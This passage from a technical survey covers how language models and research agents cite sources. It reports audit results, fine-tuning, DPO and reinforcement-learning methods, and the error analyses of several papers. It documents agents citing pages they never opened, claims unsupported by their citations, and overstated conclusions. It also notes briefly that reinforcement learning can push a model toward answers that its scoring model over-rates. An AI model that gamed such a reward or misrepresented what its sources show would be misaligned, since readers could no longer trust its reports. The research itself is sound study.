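A May 2026 audit by PwC researchers shows how much such a check would have to catch. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions. A program extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. The audit then applied three tests:

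- **Link works:** the address returns readable content.
- **Page relevant:** a language model judges whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, using its first 5,000 characters.
- **Claim supported:** a language model checks the claim's facts, numbers and dates against the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is unsure.

The paper calls the last test "Fact Check", but it measures support, not truth. These are the scores, in per cent:

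| Model | Questions with a validly cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
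| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Citations from the commercial models nearly always link to a working page, usually on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the claim. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the claims they were attached to.

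The support scores may be somewhat too low. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may be more than intended. It also checks each citation separately, so two pages that jointly support a claim can both fail. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it.

They then varied the maximum number of tool calls, which include searches, for two models. The share of supported claims changed as follows:

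| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Opus 4.6 by 22. The share of links that worked and the share of pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout, so checking only those would have missed the decline.

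Both models' scores drop, but the size of the drop is uncertain. In the main test, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, which is higher than any of its scores here with ten or more calls.

Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when combining many passages. Another possible cause is that agents cite pages they haven't read. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets, typically about 600 characters long.

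### Which errors a second pass can repair

Invented links are the easiest citation errors to catch. The agent in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) follows a rule that every link in its output must match a page it retrieved and opened. This rule doesn't catch links to real pages that fail to support the claim, which were the bigger problem in the audit.

The right repair for an unsupported claim depends on whether evidence for it exists. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were claims that the material given to the responsible agent didn't support. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, or claims taken from uncited notes, and many of these should be fixable by matching the claims to sources again. In TrajectoryKit, which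 runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, often a made-up statistic attached to a real source. The system has to delete or rewrite claims like these.

The checker also needs the original pages. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which a search agent invented a claim and the later agents passed it on accurately. Checking the report against the agents' notes would not have caught the error.

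It may be better to prevent some of these errors. Citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 when AI-Q's writing agent received snippets from the sources instead of notes. Telling the agent not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so neither recall gain is certain.

Checking citations one at a time can also miss conclusions that are too strong. In one report, an agent wrote that a system learning new tasks should protect old knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way, although some of the agent's sources supported freezing that knowledge completely. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. On one set of research questions, their automatic judge found material smoothing in 29% of Luna's main claims, 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. A human annotator agreed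 with 62% of a sample of the judge's flags, so the true shares may be lower.

Singha Roy and colleagues had two models write a second draft, giving them the full text of the documents their first drafts cited and telling them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had a much smaller effect.

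None of these checks tests whether the source itself is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from the claim through the citation and passage to the reliability of the source.

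## Training with worked examples and with preference pairs

A prompt has to explain how to cite every time the model runs. Training changes the model itself, so it can cite well without long instructions. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on pairs of an input x and a desired output y. In a retrieve-first system, x is a question with numbered passages and y is an answer with the right passage numbers after each sentence. For each pair, training lowers this loss:

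L(x, y) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, yₜ is the t-th token of the desired output, and π(yₜ | …) is the probability the model gives that token after everything before it. The loss treats a citation number like any other token. If the desired answer cites passage 3 and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the citation in the example, even if that citation is wrong.

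### Finding answers to imitate

People have written few answers with passage-level citations, so most training examples come from models. WebGLM-QA, which Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) used in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, is a typical dataset. GPT-3 wrote its 43,579 training answers from sets of references. A filter then removed citations that shared too few words with the text they were attached to, but many errors remained. When Qian and colleagues scored the answers with the entailment model used in ALCE, citation recall was only 73.8% and precision 69.5%.

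They fine-tuned six open models on this data and tested them on three question sets, always supplying the passages first. On ASQA and ELI5, these were ideal passages chosen with the answer key. The table gives citation F1 for four of the models, first with two worked examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning:

| Model | WebGLM-QA | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.8 → 81.2 | 27.8 → 51.7 | 21.0 → 48.9 |
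| Mistral-7B | 69.6 → 80.5 | 57.4 → 54.1 | 42.2 → 51.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.9 → 81.5 | 66.1 → 55.7 | 44.7 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 66.8 → 81.0 | 60.1 → 49.8 | 35.6 → 50.6 |

Llama-2, which could hardly cite before training, improved on every dataset. The newer models got worse on ASQA, mostly because their precision fell. GLM-4-9B's recall there rose from 58.5 to 61.6, but its precision dropped from 61.8 to 41.8, probably because it had learned to cite too many passages. Qian and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models don't generalise well, though the gains on ELI5 suggest that this depends on the dataset.

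They also trained a second model, a "refiner", to correct the citations in a finished answer. They first took the WebGLM-QA answers as correct, added or deleted citations at random, and trained the refiner to restore the originals. This failed because the original citations weren't good enough to use as a target. On the second attempt, they tried every combination of passages for each sentence and used the entailment model to identify the combinations that supported it.

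The refiner trained on these labels raised the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's F1 on ASQA from 55.7 to 71.1. The same entailment model produced both the labels and the scores, which could inflate the gain. But in a smaller check on WebGLM-QA, GPT-3.5 also rated the refined citations higher. Prompting a model to refine the citations, without training it for the task, made them worse.

Rejection sampling is another way to improve the examples. A model writes several answers, and only the best-scoring ones go into the training set, as in 2024 work by Chengyu Huang and colleagues.

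### LongCite: answers first, citations afterwards

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, built their training data by writing the answers first and citing them afterwards. Their models read one document of up to 128,000 tokens, with no search, and cite individual sentences in it. When they prompted existing models to answer and cite at the same time, the answers usually got worse. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4. They therefore split the work into steps:

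1. GLM-4, a large model, reads a document and writes a question about it and an answer without citations.
2. The system cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer to retrieve the closest ones, about 40 in total. GLM-4 divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for each.
3. GLM-4 rereads each cited chunk together with the chunks on either side and picks out the supporting sentences, for instance sentences 6 to 8.
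4. The system discards any example in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, since such an answer probably came from GLM-4's memory.

This produced 44,600 examples from 50,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues mixed them with 76,000 ordinary chat examples to preserve the models' general abilities, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. Although the data was made in several steps, the trained models answer and cite in one pass.

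With GPT-4o as the judge, the Llama version, LongCite-8B, reached a citation F1 of 72.0. GPT-4o itself scored 65.6, and the standard instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7. LongCite-8B's citations were also easier to check because they were shorter, averaging 85 tokens compared with GPT-4o's 220. Human raters ranked answers from GLM-4 and the two trained models in the same order as the automatic judge.

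The pipeline that made LongCite-8B's training data scored 65.8, lower than LongCite-8B itself. The filter in step 4 may explain a little of this. On one test set, the GLM-4-9B version scored 63.6 when trained with the filter and 61.2 when trained without it.

The form of the citations mattered more. Zhang and colleagues also tried a pipeline that retrieved single sentences instead of chunks. The pipeline's citations were nearly as good (62.8), but a model trained on them scored only 50.1 on that test set. They attribute the drop to the pipeline's long lists of scattered sentence numbers, which seem harder to learn than a continuous range.

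Learning to cite also improved the answers. LongCite-8B scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a model trained on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. The largest gains were on summaries of government reports. In a manual comparison, the models trained without citations relied too much on the beginning of the document. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the citation numbers help a model keep track of which parts it has covered.

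### Giving the citation numbers a meaning

*C²-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Fine-tuning a model on answers with citations made its answers less correct than fine-tuning it on answers without them. The results may differ because *C²-Cite* used only a handful of short passages per question, which gave the model less to keep track of.

According to C²-Cite, a symbol such as "[3]" has at best a weak link to the third passage in a prompt, because the model saw it refer to different things in countless texts during its original training. C²-Cite replaces the symbol with a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the passage's content. This vector, cᵢ, is the average of the vectors for all the tokens in passage i.

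As the model writes, a small classifier decides at each step whether a word or a citation comes next. For a citation, the system transforms the model's internal state hₜ and compares the result with every passage's vector:

zₜ = W · hₜ + b

p(passage i) = exp(cᵢ · zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ · zₜ)

W and b are numbers set by training. The model thus picks a source by matching content, much as dense retrieval does. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

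L = L_words + 0.2 · L_citation + 0.1 · L_classifier + 0.1 · L_attention

The first covers ordinary words, the second the choice of passage, and the third the choice between a word and a citation. The last increases the attention to a citation from the words after it, especially the nearest ones.

Yu and colleagues compared this with plain fine-tuning on three versions of a synthetic dataset, each of higher quality than the last. The scores are citation F1, averaged over ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, with Llama-3-8B:

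| Training data | Plain fine-tuning | C²-Cite |
|---|---|---|
| SynSciQA | 19.7 | 44.8 |
| SynSciQA+ | 25.6 | 46.6 |
| SynSciQA++ | 32.8 | 53.2 |

C²-Cite did better with the worst data than plain fine-tuning did with the best. Plain fine-tuning scored below the 35.3 that the same model reached with prompting alone. On ASQA, C²-Cite's F1 fell from 75.3 to 48.8 without the passage vectors and to 70.4 without the attention loss.

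The design is for retrieve-first systems, because the passages must be available before the model writes. It also changes the model's input and output layers, so developers who can only send prompts to someone else's model can't use it.

### An editor that learns to undo errors

In post-hoc retrieval, the obvious part to train is the editor that corrects the draft. RARR's editor needs a very large model, and EFEC, a small fine-tuned one, deletes too much. A better editor needs examples of a flawed draft, some evidence and the corrected version. Collecting these by hand is slow, so Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, made them backwards:

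1. Start with a question, search the web and split the results into passages. A relevance model selects up to four good ones.
2. GPT-3.5 summarises these passages. The summary is the correct text y, and the passages support it because it was written from them.
3. GPT-3.5 inserts errors into y, such as wrong dates, names, roles and quantities, to give the flawed text x.
4. A small model, T5-large, learns to produce y from x and the evidence E. Where there are fewer than four good passages, irrelevant ones fill the gaps, so the editor also learns to ignore them.

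In one example, the correct text has Dan Campbell becoming head coach of the Detroit Lions with 23 years of NFL experience, while the flawed version has him becoming assistant coach with 19 years. The set of about 6,000 examples cost roughly $250.

The same idea failed in the refiner's first attempt, but it worked here because the starting text was sound. Chen and colleagues inspected the summaries and found that they followed the evidence closely, whereas the WebGLM-QA citations were often wrong before anyone corrupted them.

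They tested PURR on the same kinds of drafts as RARR, 150 from each dataset. The scores below are automatic, and preservation counts only how many characters changed:

| Drafts | Editor | Attribution before → after | Preservation | F1_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 44.7 → 63.9 | 39.6 | 48.5 |
| | RARR | 44.7 → 53.8 | 89.6 | 67.2 |
| | PURR | 44.8 → 59.8 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 37.2 → 58.2 | 31.0 | 40.4 |
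| | RARR | 37.2 → 44.6 | 89.9 | 59.6 |
| | PURR | 36.9 → 47.1 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue | EFEC | 18.4 → 47.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| | RARR | 18.4 → 28.7 | 80.1 | 42.2 |
| | PURR | 16.8 → 33.0 | 85.8 | 47.7 |

PURR improved attribution more than RARR did while changing less of the text. It took about 2 seconds per draft on one graphics card, while RARR took about 40 seconds on dozens of specialised chips. PURR is a small trained editor, as EFEC is, so EFEC's tendency to delete text isn't a weakness of such editors in general.

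PURR can still produce nonsense. One draft said that James Marion Sims performed the first caesarean section in 1846, in the US. The evidence mentioned operations in 1500 and 1610, and PURR changed the date to 1610 and the country to the UK but left in Sims, a nineteenth-century surgeon. The correct text in PURR's training examples also always agrees with the retrieved evidence, so the examples don't teach the editor that a draft can be right when a page contradicts it.

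### From examples to pairs

Fine-tuning on worked examples trains a model only on answers with good citations. An answer with a bad citation may differ from the desired answer by a single token, for example by citing passage 4 instead of passage 3. Preference optimisation uses both answers and trains the model to favour the better one.

The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They tested it on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, not on citations. Let x be the prompt, y_w the better answer (the winner) and y_l the worse one (the loser), and suppose a hidden score r(x, y) measures how good an answer is. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe comparisons, gives the probability that a judge prefers y_w:

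p(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

The aim is a model π whose answers score highly but which stays close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was after fine-tuning. This means maximising the average, over the answers that π writes, of:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

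The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. The model that does best is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, solve the equation for r:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Putting this into the average gives β · log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*. That divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the average is highest when π = π*.

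Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels out. Replacing π* with the model in training, π_θ, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

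For example, let y_w cite the passage that supports the answer and y_l cite a different one. Suppose π_ref gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, so it slightly favours the wrong citation. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, π_θ is the same as π_ref, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then moves the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.01. With β = 0.1:

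0.1 · log(0.04/0.02) − 0.1 · log(0.01/0.03) = 0.069 + 0.110 = 0.179

σ(0.179) is 0.545, and the loss is 0.608. Each pair's influence on the next update is proportional to 1 minus this σ value, here 0.455. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly relative to the reference therefore count for more.

The loss would be the same if the two probabilities had fallen to 0.01 and 0.0025, because it depends only on the gap between the two ratios. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making good answers less likely, which is a reason to mix in some ordinary fine-tuning.

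### Automatic preference optimisation

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied preference learning to citations in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*. Their method, APO (automatic preference optimisation), is for systems that retrieve before answering. In the first stage, they fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 6,330 answers with citations to teach it the format and the basic task. The answers came from three existing datasets, with more than half from a human evaluation of commercial search engines and the rest from ExpertQA and HAGRID.

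The second stage needs pairs, which are expensive to collect from people, so Li and colleagues generated 95,263 of them from about 27,000 questions and instructions:

1. The system retrieves Wikipedia passages, and the first-stage model writes an answer with citations.
2. A critic model labels each passage as relevant to the question or not, and each statement as supported by its citations or not. The critic is a 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG, an earlier system trained to make such judgements.
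3. The system keeps statements whose cited passages are all relevant. For each one, the first-stage model writes a good version of the sentence, using the supporting passages and the text of the answer so far.
4. The model also writes one or two bad versions, each with a specific kind of error.

One kind of bad sentence relies on irrelevant passages. It may match its source perfectly and still not help to answer the question. For the other kinds, the prompt tells the model which error to make:

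- **Fabrication:** the sentence ignores the evidence but fits the rest of the answer.
- **Mistaken synthesis:** it mixes up the people, things or relationships in the passages.
- **Omission:** it leaves out an important point. In the prompt's example, the list of ingredients for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich loses the jelly.

The paper labels omissions "unsupported", which isn't quite right, since a passage that lists three ingredients still supports a sentence that names two. Training on these pairs teaches a model to give complete answers more than it teaches it to cite sources.

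Both sentences in a pair continue the same text, and Li and colleagues apply the DPO loss to each pair of sentences instead of to whole answers. For the i-th sentence, with better version sᵢʷ and worse version sᵢˡ, the loss is:

Lᵢ = −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(sᵢʷ) / π_ref(sᵢʷ) ] − β · log[ π_θ(sᵢˡ) / π_ref(sᵢˡ) ] )

Each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding sentences, and training averages the loss over the pairs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its sentences' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per sentence. The paper's derivation prints a sum of probabilities instead of a product, but this does not affect the final loss. Comparing single sentences gives the model a separate signal for each error, whereas one wrong citation in a long text is only a small part of a comparison between whole answers.

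At regular intervals, this stage also trains on the first-stage examples with their ordinary fine-tuning loss. This is meant to keep the model from overfitting to the synthetic pairs and writing worse text. When the finished system answers a question, a final step gives each sentence without a citation the citations of the next sentence that has any.

These are the main results:

| System | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | StrategyQA citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 |
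|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, reads passages first | 35.2 | 38.9 | 25.4 | 16.5 |
| Prompted, answers first | 25.0 | 33.6 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| Self-RAG | 31.7 | 70.8 | 33.8 | 21.6 |
| AGREE (fine-tuned to cite, searches again for unsupported statements) | 39.4 | 65.4 | 33.3 | 18.4 |
| APO, first stage only | 36.6 | 63.5 | 30.4 | 18.2 |
| APO, both stages | 40.5 | 71.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 |

The preference pairs added 8 points of citation F1 on average. On ASQA, though, most of the improvement over prompting came from the 6,330 worked examples. APO's citations there were barely better than Self-RAG's, but its answers were clearly more correct.

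Removing parts of the method on ASQA had these effects:

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.5 | 71.2 |
| Loss applied to whole answers | 38.9 | 67.1 |
| No fabrication pairs | 40.4 | 67.3 |
| No synthesis pairs | 40.2 | 71.2 |
| No omission pairs | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| No pairs from ASQA's own training questions | 38.8 | 69.4 |

Applying the loss sentence by sentence accounts for about half of the second stage's gain. Fabrication pairs mattered most for citations, while omission pairs mainly helped correctness, as expected from how they are made. The ablations don't cover replay or the step that fills in missing citations. That step could raise citation recall by itself, since uncited sentences score zero.

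Li and colleagues also tested whether the bad sentences are needed by fine-tuning the first-stage model on the good ones alone. On ASQA, correctness fell to 29.0 and F1 to 61.4. On ELI5, however, this method reached an F1 of 32.5, well above APO's 25.2, although correctness fell from 13.0 to 10.6. The paper's conclusion that preference methods beat this baseline therefore doesn't hold for citations on ELI5. The choice of preference loss made little difference, as three alternatives to DPO scored between 70.5 and 70.9 on ASQA.

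Fabrication was still the most common problem after training. Li and colleagues examined 50 flawed answers by hand and found that fabrication accounted for 48% of the errors and citing the wrong source for 26%. Sometimes the model invented the ending of a passage that had been cut off mid-sentence. Splitting the collection into passages more carefully might prevent this error.

What a model learns from preference pairs depends on how they are made. Front, an earlier method that Yu and colleagues describe, pairs a cited answer from GPT with one from a weaker model. The answers also differ in style and length, so the model being trained may learn those differences too. APO's pairs isolate the error better, but pairs based on whether sources support the answer can't teach a model to cite only what it used. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains for that separately, with labels that record whether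 the answer depended on a piece of information.

### What people's preferences would teach

APO's pairs contain no human judgements. Human preferences could in principle teach a model things that support scores can't, such as which sentences need a citation. In February 2026, Ando and Harada tested this in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They showed people two sentences from Wikipedia, asked which one should have a citation, and collected 2,596 usable judgements.

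People most often chose medical statements, picking them over vaguely worded ones 76% of the time. Eleven models matched people's choices in only 50% to 63% of cases, and guessing would match 50%. Most of the models chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did, presumably because their training data contained many such sentences. Llama 70B chose them 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people. All the models chose sentences with numbers and sentences with names less often than people did.

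Ando and Harada then trained five models with DPO on 1,206 of the pairs. Agreement with people improved by 5.76% on average, but that is a relative change and it varied a lot:

| Model | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +11.8% |
| Mistral Large | +9.7% |
| Llama 3B | +9.1% |
| Mistral Small | −0.2% |
| Llama 70B | −1.6% |

Llama 1B rose from chance, 50%, to about 56%, which is still below an untrained Llama 70B. Only one person judged each pair, so the experiment can't show how often people agree. If they often disagree, 63% may already be close to the highest score possible. The models didn't search or write answers, so the experiment doesn't test retrieving before answering or retrieving after.

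Most developers ask which of two answers is better overall and train on the result, without collecting separate judgements about citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined what such data rewards. They analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers from SciArena, where both systems write from the same retrieved documents, and 169 from a smaller dataset, ResearchQA. Their statistical model separates the effect of citations from the effects of length and content.

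People preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. In ResearchQA, the gain was 11.7 points and the loss was 6.5. People there also penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list.

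These are correlations, and the analysis didn't measure whether the cited sources supported the claims, so it can't show whether people preferred answers with better support. But a model trained on such data could learn to cite less often, which would lower citation recall if the missing citations were needed.

Hou and colleagues tested four language models as judges, none of which could open the sources. When the researchers gave wrong publication years or scrambled the words in titles, the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 6 to 20 points. It fell by only 2 to 4 points when they swapped the web addresses so that each title led to the wrong page. But a wrong address is surely worse than a wrong year or a scrambled title for a reader who wants to check a claim. Pairs labelled by such judges would mostly teach a model to produce references that look right. The obvious remedy,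 which Hou and colleagues recommend, is to give the judge the cited text.

### How little of this covers answer-first systems

PURR is the only one of these trained systems that searches after the answer is written. Its tests used 450 drafts from 2022 models and only automatic scores, and nobody has shown that its advantage over RARR holds with human raters or when newer models do the editing. LongCite's training data has citations added to finished answers, but GLM-4 had read the document before writing those answers. APO's answer-first competitors were prompted models that had not been trained to cite, so the large gap in its results reflects training as well as the order of retrieving and answering.

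No study here uses preference pairs to train a post-hoc system, but the method would carry over easily. An editor could learn to prefer a revision that fixes an error over a revision of the same draft that deletes the sentence or leaves a contradiction.

Yet the editor may be the wrong part to train. Chen and colleagues examined 20 of PURR's outputs that still had poor attribution. In seven, the generated questions had missed part of the draft, and in nine, the search hadn't found the best evidence. The editor caused the problem in only one. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains the search instead, using reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientific passage originally cited. After training, the model found that paper 10.4 percentage points more often. However, *ATTRICITE* treats the original citation as the right answer and leaves checking whether the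 paper supports the passage to a later step.

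## Reinforcement learning with citation rewards

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO learn from answers written before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from any automatic check, even one that outputs only yes or no, so ALCE's citation scores can serve as rewards with little change.

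Errors in those scores matter more in reinforcement learning than when a system uses the scores to pick the best of several finished answers, because reinforcement learning can train a model to write the kind of answer that the entailment model scores too highly.

### Three rewards for one answer

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer from five retrieved passages. Before this training, the model cited so rarely that reinforcement learning would have had little good behaviour to reward. They therefore first fine-tuned it on answers with citations that ChatGPT had written for about 3,000 training questions.

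After that, the model wrote its own answers and received three rewards:

- **Correctness:** 0.2 for each item in the answer key that the answer contains, and −0.2 for each one it misses. The total goes to the token that ends the answer.
- **Citation recall:** 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support, and −0.2 for each other sentence. This goes to the last token of the sentence.
- **Citation precision:** 0.2 for each citation that helps to support its sentence, and −0.2 for each one that doesn't. This goes to the closing bracket of the citation.

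For the question of when the US broke away from England, the answer key has two dates, 1776 and 1783. Suppose the answer has two sentences. The first dates the declaration of independence to 1776 and cites passages 1 and 3, but only passage 1 helps support the claim. The second dates the treaty to 1783 and cites nothing.

| Token | Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket, passage 1 | Supports the sentence | +0.2 |
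| Closing bracket, passage 3 | Adds nothing | −0.2 |
| End of sentence 1 | The citations support it | +0.2 |
| End of sentence 2 | No citation | −0.2 |
| End of the answer | Both dates are present | +0.4 |

The total is 0.4. If the model had left out passage 3 and given the second sentence one good citation, the total would have been 1.2.

With one overall reward, the last token would get the whole 0.4 and every other token would get 0. Training could then trace the lower score to passage 3 and the missing citation only by comparing many answers.

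### Rejection sampling and PPO

Huang and colleagues used these rewards in two ways. The first is rejection sampling. In the version with one overall reward, the system keeps the best of 16 answers to each question as a training example.

In the fine-grained version, the model builds the answer one sentence at a time. It writes two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers, and the system keeps the best eight of the 16 results. Both versions add up the same three rewards, but the fine-grained version can drop a bad sentence immediately, while the other has to accept or reject a whole answer.

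The second way is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the model directly from the rewards. The reward for token t is:

rₜ = (citation and correctness rewards on token t) − β · log( π_θ(t) / π_start(t) )

Here π_θ(t) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the token, and π_start(t) is the probability that the model from before this stage assigns to it. The penalty keeps the two models close, much as the reference model does in DPO.

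A second network, the value model, estimates how much reward is still to come at each point in the answer. If the answer turns out better than that estimate after token t, the token has a positive advantage, Aₜ. Training raises the average of:

min( ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

The ratio ρₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one round brings no further benefit. This limits how much a few lucky answers can change the model.

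The table compares the methods on two of the three question sets. "Separate" means the fine-grained version of a method, and "overall" means the version with one reward.

| Model | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
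| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 34.2 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| After copying ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| PPO, overall | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| PPO, separate | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling, overall | 38.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 11.6 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
| Rejection sampling, separate | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
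| Both, overall | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 11.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Both, separate | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Most of the improvement on ASQA came from copying ChatGPT, which raised citation recall by about 61 points. The best use of rewards added only three more. Rewards made a bigger difference to citation precision on ASQA and to both citation scores on ELI5, but they didn't make the ELI5 answers more correct. Rewards barely changed the citation scores on QAMPARI, where answers are lists. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the other two training sets contain ordinary prose.

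Separate rewards helped rejection sampling much more than they helped PPO. Placing each reward at the right token therefore seems to matter less than checking the answer after every sentence.

The model needs a reward for correctness as well as for citations. In a test with rejection sampling, training on correctness alone cut ASQA citation recall from 77.7 to 49.5. Training on the citation rewards alone raised it to 79.4 but lowered correctness on QAMPARI from 17.5 to 12.6.

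The citation gains may be somewhat inflated, because the same entailment model supplied the rewards and the test scores. The gains did carry over to ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions the model hadn't trained on, where the share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, though an entailment model produced that score too. A separate measure of how many claims were true, which none of the rewards used, stayed at about 84%.

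Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from the best model. Their percentages correspond to 19 citation errors, including 12 misreadings of the cited passages and six redundant citations. Some of the redundant citations occurred when none of the passages was relevant and the model answered from memory but cited one anyway.

### Research agents and chains of evidence

A research agent may search and open pages dozens of times before it answers, so its final citations depend on many earlier decisions. The 2026 systems described below all train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. The agent attempts the same question several times, and attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, gets this advantage:

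Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In plain GRPO, every token the agent writes in an attempt gets the same advantage. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct, well-researched answer.

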